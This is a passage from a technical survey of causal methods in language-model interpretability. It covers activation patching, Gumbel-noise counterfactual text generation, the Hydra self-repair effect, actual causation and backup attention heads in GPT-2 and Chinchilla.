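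The output metric also matters because the same change in a model's logits, its scores for the possible next tokens, can have a large or small effect on the probabilities computed from them. With only two candidates, raising the difference between their logits from −1 to 1 raises the first one's probability from 27% to 73%, but raising the difference from 4 to 6 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. A component that adds 2 to the difference can therefore look important or negligible, depending on what the rest of the network contributes. Probability can also hide components that push towards the wrong answer, because in a corrupted run the probability of the right answer is often already close to zero and can barely fall further. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which for "he" and "she" is the logarithm of the ratio that Vig and colleagues used.

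Mueller and colleagues made these choices uniform so that methods could compete. For a circuit C in a network N, with m the logit difference and ∅ the network with every component ablated, they define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full network's logit difference. One of their two scores is the average distance of this value from 1 as the circuit grows from a thousandth of the connections to all of them, so lower is better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits found by a fast, gradient-based approximation to patching scored 0.03 when the method used replacement values from a changed prompt, and 0.29 or 0.30 when it used averages or learned constants. Random circuits scored 0.75. The comparison somewhat favours changed prompts, because the final test also used them.

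Surprisingly, patching every connection exactly did not always beat the approximations. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, a newer model with half a billion parameters, where the best approximation reached 0.01. Mueller and colleagues had to run the exact method on fewer examples, which may account for some of this. Another likely cause is that exact patching measures one connection at a time, while a circuit test ablates thousands together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task (2025)* reports that in a competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

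Those interactions have become a main subject of research in 2026. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two procedures that many researchers had treated as interchangeable. One inserts a component's clean value into a corrupted run, as Meng and colleagues did, and the other inserts its corrupted value into a clean run. The results differ by exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the network. In the ReLU version of the XOR network, that interaction is the difference between h2's effect of −1 starting from (1,0) and its effect of −2 starting from (1,1).

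In GPT-2 small, restoring a head's clean value and corrupting it can have effects of very different sizes. For one of the heads that copy the correct name in the IOI task, putting its clean value into a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.29, apparently because other heads already have much of the same effect. Across all heads, the rankings from the two procedures had a correlation of 0.996 for prompts that differed only in a singular or plural word, but 0.51 for IOI prompts with more substantial changes. In GPT-2 medium, the IOI correlation was only 0.15. Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong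 name when the circuit is ablated.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time may completely miss an interaction. The XOR network illustrates this on input (1,0), where h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. If a term k(h1 − 1)h2 is added to its output equation, changing only h1 or only h2 leaves that term at zero, so no single patch reveals k. Setting h1 to 2 and h2 to 1 together gives y = k. In 185 tests on GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found no interaction of the type they considered that was completely invisible to single patches. But in 171 of the tests, the interaction they had predicted from the connection between the two components was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both at once.

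Kadu and colleagues also measured one interaction directly. In the IOI circuit, one group of heads steers the name-copying heads towards the right name. They changed a steering head, held the output of a name-copying head fixed, and checked whether that output still had the same effect on the answer. In the median run the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, and a preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts met their criteria in all eight sentence templates. This is compatible with the much larger interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report, because they let everything else in the network change along with the input, while Kadu and colleagues changed only one upstream head. Kadu and colleagues call their result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

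## Sampled text: what a language model would have written otherwise

The experiments on GPT-2 measured changes in probabilities and logits, which a network computes deterministically from its input. Users of a language model mostly see text, which takes a further step to produce. At each position the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the input and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the sampler takes the most probable token, so the text is a function of the prompt.

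When the temperature is above zero, the equations of the forward pass give the probabilities of the next token but don't determine the token itself. Those probabilities are enough for questions about association or intervention, whose answers are themselves probabilities, but not for counterfactual questions. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that gives blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. The counterfactual question is what the model would have added if it had picked purple. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue, the new text reflects both the changed word and a new random draw. Separating the two effects requires an assumption about what the random draw would have been if the model had picked purple.

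### Gumbel noise as an outside variable

Chatzi and colleagues put the luck into exogenous variables. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, independently did the same. Every token t at every position i gets its own noise value g_i(t) from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value at or below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The sampler adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

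token_i = argmax over t of [log p_i(t) + g_i(t)]

With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly the probability p_i(t) that the network assigned to it. The text is a deterministic function of the prompt, the weights and the noise, so the model has the form of an SCM and Pearl's three-step procedure applies.

The two groups carry out the abduction step differently. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each position, which takes only a few integers, and regenerate the same noise for the altered text, so they get a single counterfactual text. Ravfogel and colleagues work with text whose noise nobody saved. They draw a total for each observed token, draw lower totals for all the other tokens it could have been, and subtract the logits to get noise values that could have produced the text. Because many different noise values could have produced it, they get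 a distribution over counterfactual texts.

Gumbel noise has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler drew token t when the probabilities were p, and a change to the prompt would have made them p′. Stability rules out any other token s for which

p′(s)/p(s) ≤ p′(t)/p(t)

so a competitor can replace t only if its probability grew by a larger factor. The reason is that t won by having a higher total than s. With the noise held fixed, the lead of t over s changes only through the two log probabilities, and it can't shrink unless s gained more than t. In the example Chatzi and colleagues give, the sampler drew A when A and B had probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, it would still have drawn A.

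### One observation, several answers

Other deterministic models give the same probabilities and different counterfactuals. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, demonstrates this with a toy language model whose prompt X and reply Y are each 0 or 1. Let the reply be 1 with probability 0.4 on prompt 1 and 0.5 on prompt 0 (Beckers uses letters for these numbers). Only four rules lead from a prompt to a reply, so a deterministic model needs an outside variable that selects one of them. Here are two ways to set its probabilities:

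| Rule selected by the noise | Probability in model A | Probability in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply equals prompt | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reply is the opposite of the prompt | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reply is always 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reply is always 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

On prompt 1, the "equals prompt" and "always 1" rules give a reply of 1, and their probabilities sum to 0.4 in both models. On prompt 0, the "opposite" and "always 1" rules give a reply of 1, and their probabilities sum to 0.5 in both models, so no experiment that varies the prompt can distinguish the two.

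Suppose the prompt was 1 and the reply was 1, and we want the chance that the reply would have been 0 had the prompt been 0. In model A the chance is 1, because only the rule "equals prompt" could have produced the observed reply. In model B it is 0, because only "always 1" could have. In Beckers's own model it is 0.5, because there is no hidden rule and the model draws a new reply for the new prompt.

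Gumbel noise gives the same answer as model B. A reply of 1 on prompt 1 requires log 0.4 + g(1) > log 0.6 + g(0), so g(1) must exceed g(0) by more than log 1.5, or about 0.41. On prompt 0 both replies have probability 0.5, so the reply is 1 whenever g(1) is larger than g(0). Since the observed reply on prompt 1 was 1, g(1) is larger, and the reply on prompt 0 would also have been 1.

With two possible replies, any stable model gives that answer, but with three, stable models can disagree. Beckers borrows an example in which replies a, b and c have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on the actual prompt, and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 on the alternative. The observed reply was b, which is impossible on the alternative prompt. Gumbel noise gives a and c probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 on that prompt, whereas a fresh draw gives 0.4 and 0.6. Both satisfy stability, but Beckers objects that observing b doesn't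 justify the higher probability for c.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they need to justify their choice of noise. They appeal to a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which each option gets a partly random score and the person picks the option with the highest score. They prove that, in a model of this form, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. They assume the form itself, and support that assumption mainly by its long use in research on decisions.

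### The random numbers a computer actually uses

Modelling the sampler as it is implemented does not avoid the choice of SCM. Nearly all computers are deterministic and take their "random" numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting value, such as the time of day, into a sequence that looks random. A common sampler takes one such number u between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order, and stops at the first token where the sum reaches u. Holding u fixed gives another SCM to choose from.

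Its answers depend on the order of the vocabulary. In the example with replies a, b and c, suppose the order is a, b, c. Then observing b means that u was between 0.3 and 0.7. On the alternative prompt, a covers the range up to 0.4 and c covers the rest, so a has a chance of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Other orders give other results:

| Treatment of the draw | Chance of a | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 0.40 | 0.60 |
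| Gumbel noise | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| One number, order a, b, c | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One number, order b, a, c | 1 | 0 |
| One number, order a, c, b | 0 | 1 |

Few people who ask what a model would have replied want the answer to depend on the order of its vocabulary. Beckers makes a similar objection about the sampler's random seed. If the seed is the time of day, the most likely reply to a different prompt can differ completely between Tuesday and Wednesday.

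### When the three rungs coincide

Beckers therefore prefers what he calls the idealised interpretation, in which the token itself is a random variable and no hidden variable determines its value. His causal model is nondeterministic because it assigns each variable a probability distribution given its parents, where an SCM would assign a function. An observation shows what happened under the parents' actual values, so a counterfactual that keeps those values must also keep the outcome. If any parent has a different value, the original probabilities apply, unaffected by the observation.

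Every token in a reply has the whole prompt among its parents. Changing the prompt therefore changes the parents of every token, and the observed reply becomes irrelevant. In symbols, if prompt x produced reply y, then for any different prompt x*

P(reply would have been y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

The right-hand side is an ordinary output probability. The associational, interventional and counterfactual questions are different but have the same numerical answer. We can find out what a model might have replied to another prompt by running it on that prompt, even if it is a commercial model whose sampler is secret.

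The theorem covers only changes to the prompt, and Beckers leaves counterfactuals about a model's parameters to future work. The theorem also depends on which variables the causal model contains. Chatzi and colleagues include the computed distribution as a variable between the text and the token. If Beckers's model did the same, each token's only parent would be that distribution, and a new prompt that left the distribution exactly unchanged would have to leave the token unchanged. Interventional and counterfactual probabilities would then differ. Beckers notes a related failure in models of sequential decisions, where the next state doesn't depend on all the earlier ones. Exact equality must be rare in language models, but it is odd that a difference in the tenth decimal place could determine whether the token is certain to stay the same or is sampled again.

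His case for the idealised interpretation is partly practical and partly about what people mean by a language model. Computer scientists usually define the meaning of a probabilistic program by its distributions and ignore how a machine generates the random numbers. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) describes an older philosophical dispute behind this case. Pearl holds that adding unobserved variables can always turn a probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one. The statistician Philip Dawid replies that such variables often correspond to nothing real, and that counterfactuals are then meaningless. Beckers agrees with Dawid about the variables but thinks the counterfactuals still make sense if the model is causally complete, that is, if it leaves out no cause that matters. He gives language models as an example of causal completeness, because people built them.

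This example seems open to doubt, because the number u is real in a running language model. It is stored in memory, determines the token, and doesn't depend on the prompt. Someone who declined to bet on heads and then saw the coin land heads will say she would have won, since betting wouldn't have affected the coin. Likewise, an engineer who has logged u can rerun the program with a new prompt and the same u, and truthfully report what the original run would have produced with that prompt. The idealised model is complete only as a description of the distribution that the model's designers intended, which is admittedly what most people are asking about.

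### What shared noise is good for

Even if there is no special reason to think Gumbel noise is the true mechanism, it is useful for comparing texts. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to know whether edits to a model have side effects. If the noise is held fixed, an edit that changes no probabilities returns exactly the original text, so any difference comes from the edit. With fresh noise, even an unedited model generates different text each time, so a difference wouldn't show that the edit had an effect.

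One experiment used MEMIT, a successor to ROME, to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. On 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, this edit and a similar one that moved koalas to New Zealand changed about 10–15% of the text, and the other interventions tested were less precise. Some of the difference arises because one changed word alters the context for everything after it. In a separate test on 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome, and these often changed other details as well. For example, a sentence saying that Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308 became one about Pope Hadrian in 1108.

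Chatzi and colleagues looked for bias by having Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, invent census records. The median income was the same for the 114 fictional men and women. But when the researchers changed a person's sex and regenerated the later fields with the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, while most women's stayed the same or rose. One could also estimate an average effect of this kind from many fresh draws, but sharing the noise removes some of the random variation. Beckers cites later work in which sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed to compare models.

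Stability is a handicap when explaining an output by finding a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different output. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel counterfactuals always raise the probability of the observed token, which hides such changes. The noise is also tied to positions in the text, so if the altered text has one extra word near the start, each later position still favours its old token even though the sentence has shifted by one. Beckers suggests choosing the bias to suit the task by drawing afresh from a restricted set of outcomes. The set could contain only the stable ones or, for explanations, only those far from the original.

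### Activations and concepts

Researchers can study a network's internals without involving the sampler by asking about probabilities instead of words. McGrath and colleagues say that the causal model in this setting is known with complete certainty. Yet Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

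Joshi and colleagues ask what a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have output if its layer-5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that activation patching carries out only the action step of Pearl's procedure, and they leave open the question of when patching coincides with a counterfactual. But when the prompt is recorded, as it is here, the counterfactual is just a second forward pass with one change. Because they define each layer as a function of the layer before, replacing all of layer 5 must give exactly the output for the Colosseum prompt, provided the two prompts have the same number of tokens. They also classify the claim that a component was necessary for a particular output as counterfactual. They define necessity as the output changing when the component is set to zero, which can be checked with two forward passes.

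Doubts about a language model's counterfactuals are much better founded when they concern human concepts. Consider whether a model would have refused a request if it had represented the request as harmful. No variable in the program is labelled "harmful", so the question needs an alignment map from activations to the concept. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available data, no method can tell which of them a direction in activation space represents. Adding that direction to the activations may change both. Two maps can fit all the data and still disagree about which activations represent "the same prompt, but seen as harmful". Each map then gives a different counterfactual output, even though the network computes both outputs exactly.

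Both papers can be right, because McGrath and colleagues are certain about the equations between activations, while Joshi and colleagues have doubts about what the activations mean. Their claim is too strong only if it also covers raw activations. The "controlled supervision" they ask for would be data in which one concept changes while the others stay the same.

### How often papers claim too much

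Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often interpretability papers use stronger causal language than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, place each method and claim on Pearl's ladder under human oversight. In their codebook, probing, which trains a classifier to read a concept from activations, counts as association, patching and ablation count as intervention, and words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" count as counterfactual.

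Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%) were worded above the rung of their method. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two for 23. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space is probably not the cause. The average rate was 64% in papers on discovering circuits and 35% in applied work.

These percentages are uncertain. When seven language models classified the same claims with a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Opus 4.5's own figure was 41.9%. Agreement about the claims' wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. They call the study a pilot and stress that it does not assess whether the papers' findings are correct.

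The ladder may also be the wrong way to measure many of these claims. Most of the one-rung gaps come from patching or ablation results written up with phrases like "the circuit", which suggests that no other circuit would explain the behaviour equally well. Even a perfect counterfactual experiment on one circuit wouldn't establish that uniqueness. The two-rung gaps look like clearer overstatements, because those researchers only observed activations, and a probe can find information that the network never uses. But even these gaps depend on how one reads the verb "encodes". The codebook treats it as counterfactual, while a checklist for authors in the same appendix classifies "X encodes Y" as association, in which case a probing study would have no gap.

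## A 7-billion-parameter model that compensates for removed layers

Setting a component to zero, as Joshi and colleagues do to test whether it is necessary, can change the output little even when the component contributed a lot. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that this often happens in a language model with 7 billion parameters, because later layers partly make up for what a removed layer would have contributed. To explain this, they wrote out the whole transformer as an SCM and compared the direct and total effects of its layers.

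### The transformer in equations

The model belongs to DeepMind's Chinchilla family and has 32 layers. Its residual stream follows the equation given earlier, z_t^l = z_t^(l−1) + a_t^l + m_t^l. The remaining equations are

a_t^l = Attn(z_1^(l−1), …, z_t^(l−1))
m_t^l = MLP(z_t^(l−1))
π_t = RMSNorm(z_t^L) W_U

MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the feedforward network, L is the last layer, and π_t is the list of logits at position t. RMSNorm divides the final vector by its root-mean-square size σ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the result into one logit per token in the vocabulary. The input tokens are the exogenous variables, and everything the equations compute from them, including the logits, is endogenous.

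As written, these equations give each layer's feedforward network the stream before that layer's attention output is added. This doesn't match the experiments, because McGrath and colleagues count a layer's feedforward network as downstream of its attention, which requires m_t^l = MLP(z_t^(l−1) + a_t^l). The correction adds one arrow per layer, which matters because feedforward networks do much of the compensating.

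### Direct effects from the unembedding

Substituting each layer's equation for the residual stream into the next one turns the final state into a sum, so the logits are

π_t = (1/σ) · (z_t^0 + a_t^1 + m_t^1 + … + a_t^L + m_t^L) · G W_U

where z_t^0 is the token's embedding and G contains the constants from RMSNorm. If σ is fixed, every layer adds its own separate amount to each logit. Passing one layer's output a through the unembedding on its own gives that amount, u(a). Now suppose an ablation replaces a with ã while all other layers keep their original outputs. The other terms cancel, which leaves

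direct effect = u(ã) − u(a)

With ã = 0, this is the layer's unembedded contribution with its sign reversed. It is nearly the same if ã comes from an unrelated prompt, since the layer's output on that prompt is unlikely to favour the same token. An ordinary ablation makes the same replacement but lets all later layers recompute their outputs, so it measures the total effect.

A small example shows why σ has to be fixed. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the learned constants are 1, and the logit is the first coordinate after normalisation. One layer adds (6, 0) and everything else adds up to (1, 1), so the final vector is (7, 1), σ is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, and the logit is 7/5 = 1.4. The layer's share of the logit is 6/5 = 1.2. Removing the layer with σ fixed lowers the logit by 1.2, to 0.2. But if the network recomputes σ, it falls from 5 to 1 and the logit becomes 1, a drop of only 0.4,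 even though no later layer has changed its output.

Fixing σ therefore leaves out a real effect of the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect by ablating single attention heads in several model families. On the tokens where a head mattered most, the change in normalisation made up for around 30% of the head's direct effect on average across many layers, which they treat as a rough indication. In one small model, setting a head in the last attention layer to zero could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it. Since σ is computed from activations, one could also treat it as a separate mediator.

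### How later layers responded

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). At the last token, they measured both effects of every attention and feedforward layer on the logit of the model's top answer. They took replacement values from 15 other prompts and averaged the resulting effects because single replacements were noisy.

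For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded each layer's direct contribution before and after an ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. Late feedforward layers compensated differently. In the intact model, these layers often lowered the logit of the top answer, which the researchers call erasure, and they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that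 answer was ablated.

The sum of these downstream changes is the compensation for one ablation on one prompt. It tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost logit it restored. Nearly all of the compensation at that layer came from weaker erasure. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

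*Interpretability in the Wild* had found similar behaviour in GPT-2 small and suggested that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness, but did not test this.

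### Two graphs of one computation

The layer equations and the sum over layers describe the same computation but have different causal graphs. In the graph of the layer equations, the residual states form a chain, and a layer can affect the logits only through the next residual state. In the graph of the sum, substitution has eliminated the residual states, and each layer's output has arrows to all later layers and to the logits.

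Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by adding −0.7x. As a chain, this is

z1 = x, z2 = z1 − 0.7·z1, y = z2

and with the components linked pairwise it is

m = −0.7x, y = x + m

If x is 1, removing it lowers y by 0.3 in both graphs. In the pairwise graph, the removal directly lowers y by 1, and the later component restores 0.7. In the chain, x has no direct effect on y, because holding z2 fixed also fixes y. So the claim that later layers restore 70% of a loss makes sense only in the pairwise graph, since the chain has no direct loss to restore.

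Neither graph is wrong. Meng and colleagues restored whole residual states, which are variables only in the chain, whereas McGrath and colleagues wanted to separate the contributions of layers. *MechRL* (2026) uses a finer graph for GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads and 12 feedforward layers as nodes and roughly 32,000 edges, and explicitly treats this level of detail as a modelling choice.

### A cause with no total effect

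McGrath and colleagues reduce their findings to a toy equation, y = x + f(x, u), in which u is the input, x copies u, and f stands for a later layer. Two choices of f make the removal of x leave y unchanged:

erasure: f = −x
self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

With u = 1, the values are as follows.

| Function | x | f | y | y under do(x = 0) | y under do(x = 0) with f held at its original value |
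|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Erasure | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The total effect of removing x is zero in both rows, and the direct effect is −1. The self-repair function only protects against removal. Setting x to 2 would give y = 3, so we assume that x can only be 0 or 1.

Did x cause y to be 1 in the first row? Philosophers call such cases preemption and often draw them as small networks of neurons. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) discusses an example in which neuron C makes a final neuron fire and also blocks a backup route from neuron A. The final neuron would have fired even without C, but most people still judge that C caused it to fire and that A did not.

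Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes a definition that agrees with this judgement. An event is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. Both the event and the outcome occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome no longer occurs.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

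In the self-repair row, holding f at 0 and changing x to 0 turns y from 1 to 0. So x = 1 is an actual cause of y = 1, even though removing x alone does not change y.

The definition also makes x = 1 an actual cause of y = 0 in the erasure row, which is less convincing. Halpern discusses a story with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives, as he would have if the bodyguard had done nothing. Yet the antidote counts as a cause of his survival, because with the poison held in place he would have died without it. Halpern finds this verdict unreasonable and would avoid it by also considering how normal it is for the poison to be there without the antidote. The corresponding situation in a network is a layer erasing something that no layer wrote, which perhaps no input ever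 produces.

McGrath and colleagues suggest this framework for deciding whether the original layer or the compensating ones are responsible for an output. The direct-effect calculation already does what the second condition requires, since it holds all other layers at their actual values. A layer is therefore an actual cause of the model's top answer if its direct effect is large enough to change that answer. But if the outcome is the exact value of a logit, nearly every component counts as a cause, so the definition is only informative for coarser outcomes.

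Whether x counts as a cause of y also depends on the choice of variables. Substituting the self-repair function into the toy equation gives y = u for both allowed values of x. This leaves no f to hold fixed, so x is no longer a cause.

### Paths that cancel

Causal discovery, the attempt to recover a causal graph from data, has a related problem. Many of its methods assume faithfulness, which in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) means that every conditional independence in the data follows from the graph. In the standard counterexample, Y = αX + ε_Y and Z = βY − αβX + ε_Z. The two paths from X to Z cancel, so X and Z are independent even though X affects Z. Erasure is the case α = −1 and β = 1 without noise. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives the example of birth control pills, which can cause thrombosis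 but also prevent pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis.

Researchers often justify the assumption by arguing that exact cancellation is rare. *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (2022) proves that violations have probability zero in the linear models it covers if the coefficients are drawn independently at random from continuous distributions. Training doesn't choose weights this way. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that cancellation is very likely in engineered and evolved systems, which often contain pathways that keep some quantity stable. For example, if gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, B may compensate so well that suppressing A leaves C unchanged.

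Compensation of 70% can have practical consequences similar to those of exact cancellation. Discovery algorithms can miss weak dependence when data is limited, and researchers looking for circuits usually discard components whose effects fall below a threshold. They may therefore discard a component if compensation removes most of its effect.

Mazaheri and colleagues replace faithfulness with the weaker assumption that intervening on one variable changes another when a direct arrow is the only path from the first to the second. They find the remaining arrows by intervening on several variables at once. In the toy equation, setting x to 0 changes f, and setting x to 0 while holding f fixed changes y, which reveals the arrow from x to y. They tested the method only on synthetic data because they had no real datasets with interventions on many variables, but researchers can make such interventions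 freely in trained networks.

Circuit researchers such as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024) use "faithful" in its other sense, for a circuit that preserves the model's behaviour on its own. A circuit without backup heads can easily pass that test, because the backups contribute little while the circuit is intact.

### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes how ablating one component at a time can mislead when components are redundant. He classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, which researchers can uncover by ablating the components they already know and looking for new ones that now matter. Overdetermination is harder to detect. If two neurons are both active and each is enough to produce an effect, ablating either one alone doesn't change the effect, so researchers have no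 first component to start from.

The definition of actual cause is less helpful here. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. Neither event alone is an actual cause of the fire, but the two together are. Suppose we add a variable for "a match fell and no lightning struck" and let the fire depend on that variable and the lightning. The lightning is then a cause by itself, and the match isn't part of any cause. Halpern regards this as a strength, because we choose variables to express what we care about. That defence seems weaker for a network, where we hope the verdict depends on the computation.

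It is unclear how much overdetermination language models contain. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each still makes a measurable difference.

The second problem is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In a well-known example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Her survival depends on her ducking, which depends on the boulder, but she would also have survived without the boulder. The erasure equation has the same structure, since y depends on f and f depends on x, but y does not depend on x. Mueller expects such failures to be common in networks unless all the information passes through one intermediate variable, as it does in the chain of residual states.

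Mueller illustrates the problem with a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The circuit's nodes were sparse features, learned variables tied to directions in activation space. One feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in a sequence, had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show how the model computed it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. He found features for particular numbers in the first layer, then for lists of numbers, and then for increasing sequences. He recommends keeping some components that affect only other components, although keeping all of them would make the graph too large to understand.

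### Backups and counterweights

The best-documented backup heads are in GPT-2 small's circuit for the IOI task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs after the removal lowered the lead by another 0.57, so their response accounts for part of the repair.

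They also developed a way to find backups. It measures each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by the increase. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, this ranking scored 0.94 at finding the known backups, while ranking by the best attribution score from the intact model reached 0.67. Gong and colleagues prove that some of this gap is unavoidable, since a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component. In eight other models, adding the heads their method found to an incomplete circuit helped more than adding random heads. It helped more than adding the next heads of the same known type, a stronger comparison, in only five of the eight.

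Rushing and Nanda had found that, on ordinary text, compensation for a single removed head varied greatly between tokens. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. They doubted that a single mechanism explained it. They also observed backup heads copying names in other contexts when nothing had been ablated, which suggests that "backup" describes a head's role in one task rather than a special kind of head.

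Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation after all, and that nothing switches on. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of only removing this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (halfway between the values for a true and a false statement) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later unit r was close to a straight line,

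E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope γ_r reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so those units counteracted the signal, and did so less as it weakened. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the units' contributions at the half-steps fairly well.

In an SCM, a compensating layer applies the same rule to a different input. The disagreement is about the shape of that rule. The toy self-repair function is a switch, while erasure is a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines, which is compatible with heads that look dormant. For example, a head with own_r = 0.5 and γ_r = −0.5 contributes nothing at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 0, but its slope is the same throughout. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the linear law, all with negative slopes.

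Their main experiments cover one task, and they chose units for having weights that promote or suppress words related to truth. The response also levels off beyond the normal range of the signal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that this kind of compensation can run out. When the experimenters removed ten attention heads one by one from Pythia-410M, the heads that had been suppressing the answer did so less and less until they had almost stopped, while other heads contributed more and more. Cutting only the direct paths from the removed heads to selected backups did not produce the backup response, so the response must depend at least partly on other routes.

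### Searching for actual causes

Ablating combinations of components would uncover more of these causes, but there are very many combinations. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every minimal actual cause of a network's prediction under Halpern's definition. Each variable can be changed, held at its actual value, or left to follow its own equation, so 28 variables give 3^28, or about 2.3 × 10^13, possibilities. The algorithm computes bounds on the network's output for whole groups of possibilities at once and discards groups that cannot change the prediction. It handled problems with up to 28 variables within three minutes each. In 68.7% of the cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause, so reporting only one would usually have left out others.

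Their variables are features of the input, such as a loan applicant's income and expenses, and their SCM describes how these features affect one another in the world. The method treats the network only as a function from features to a prediction, so it can't detect one layer compensating for another. Applying it to activations would be far harder. Even at one token position, the Chinchilla model has 64 attention and feedforward outputs, which gives about 3.4 × 10^30 possibilities. Each output is also a long vector that could be replaced with endlessly many others.

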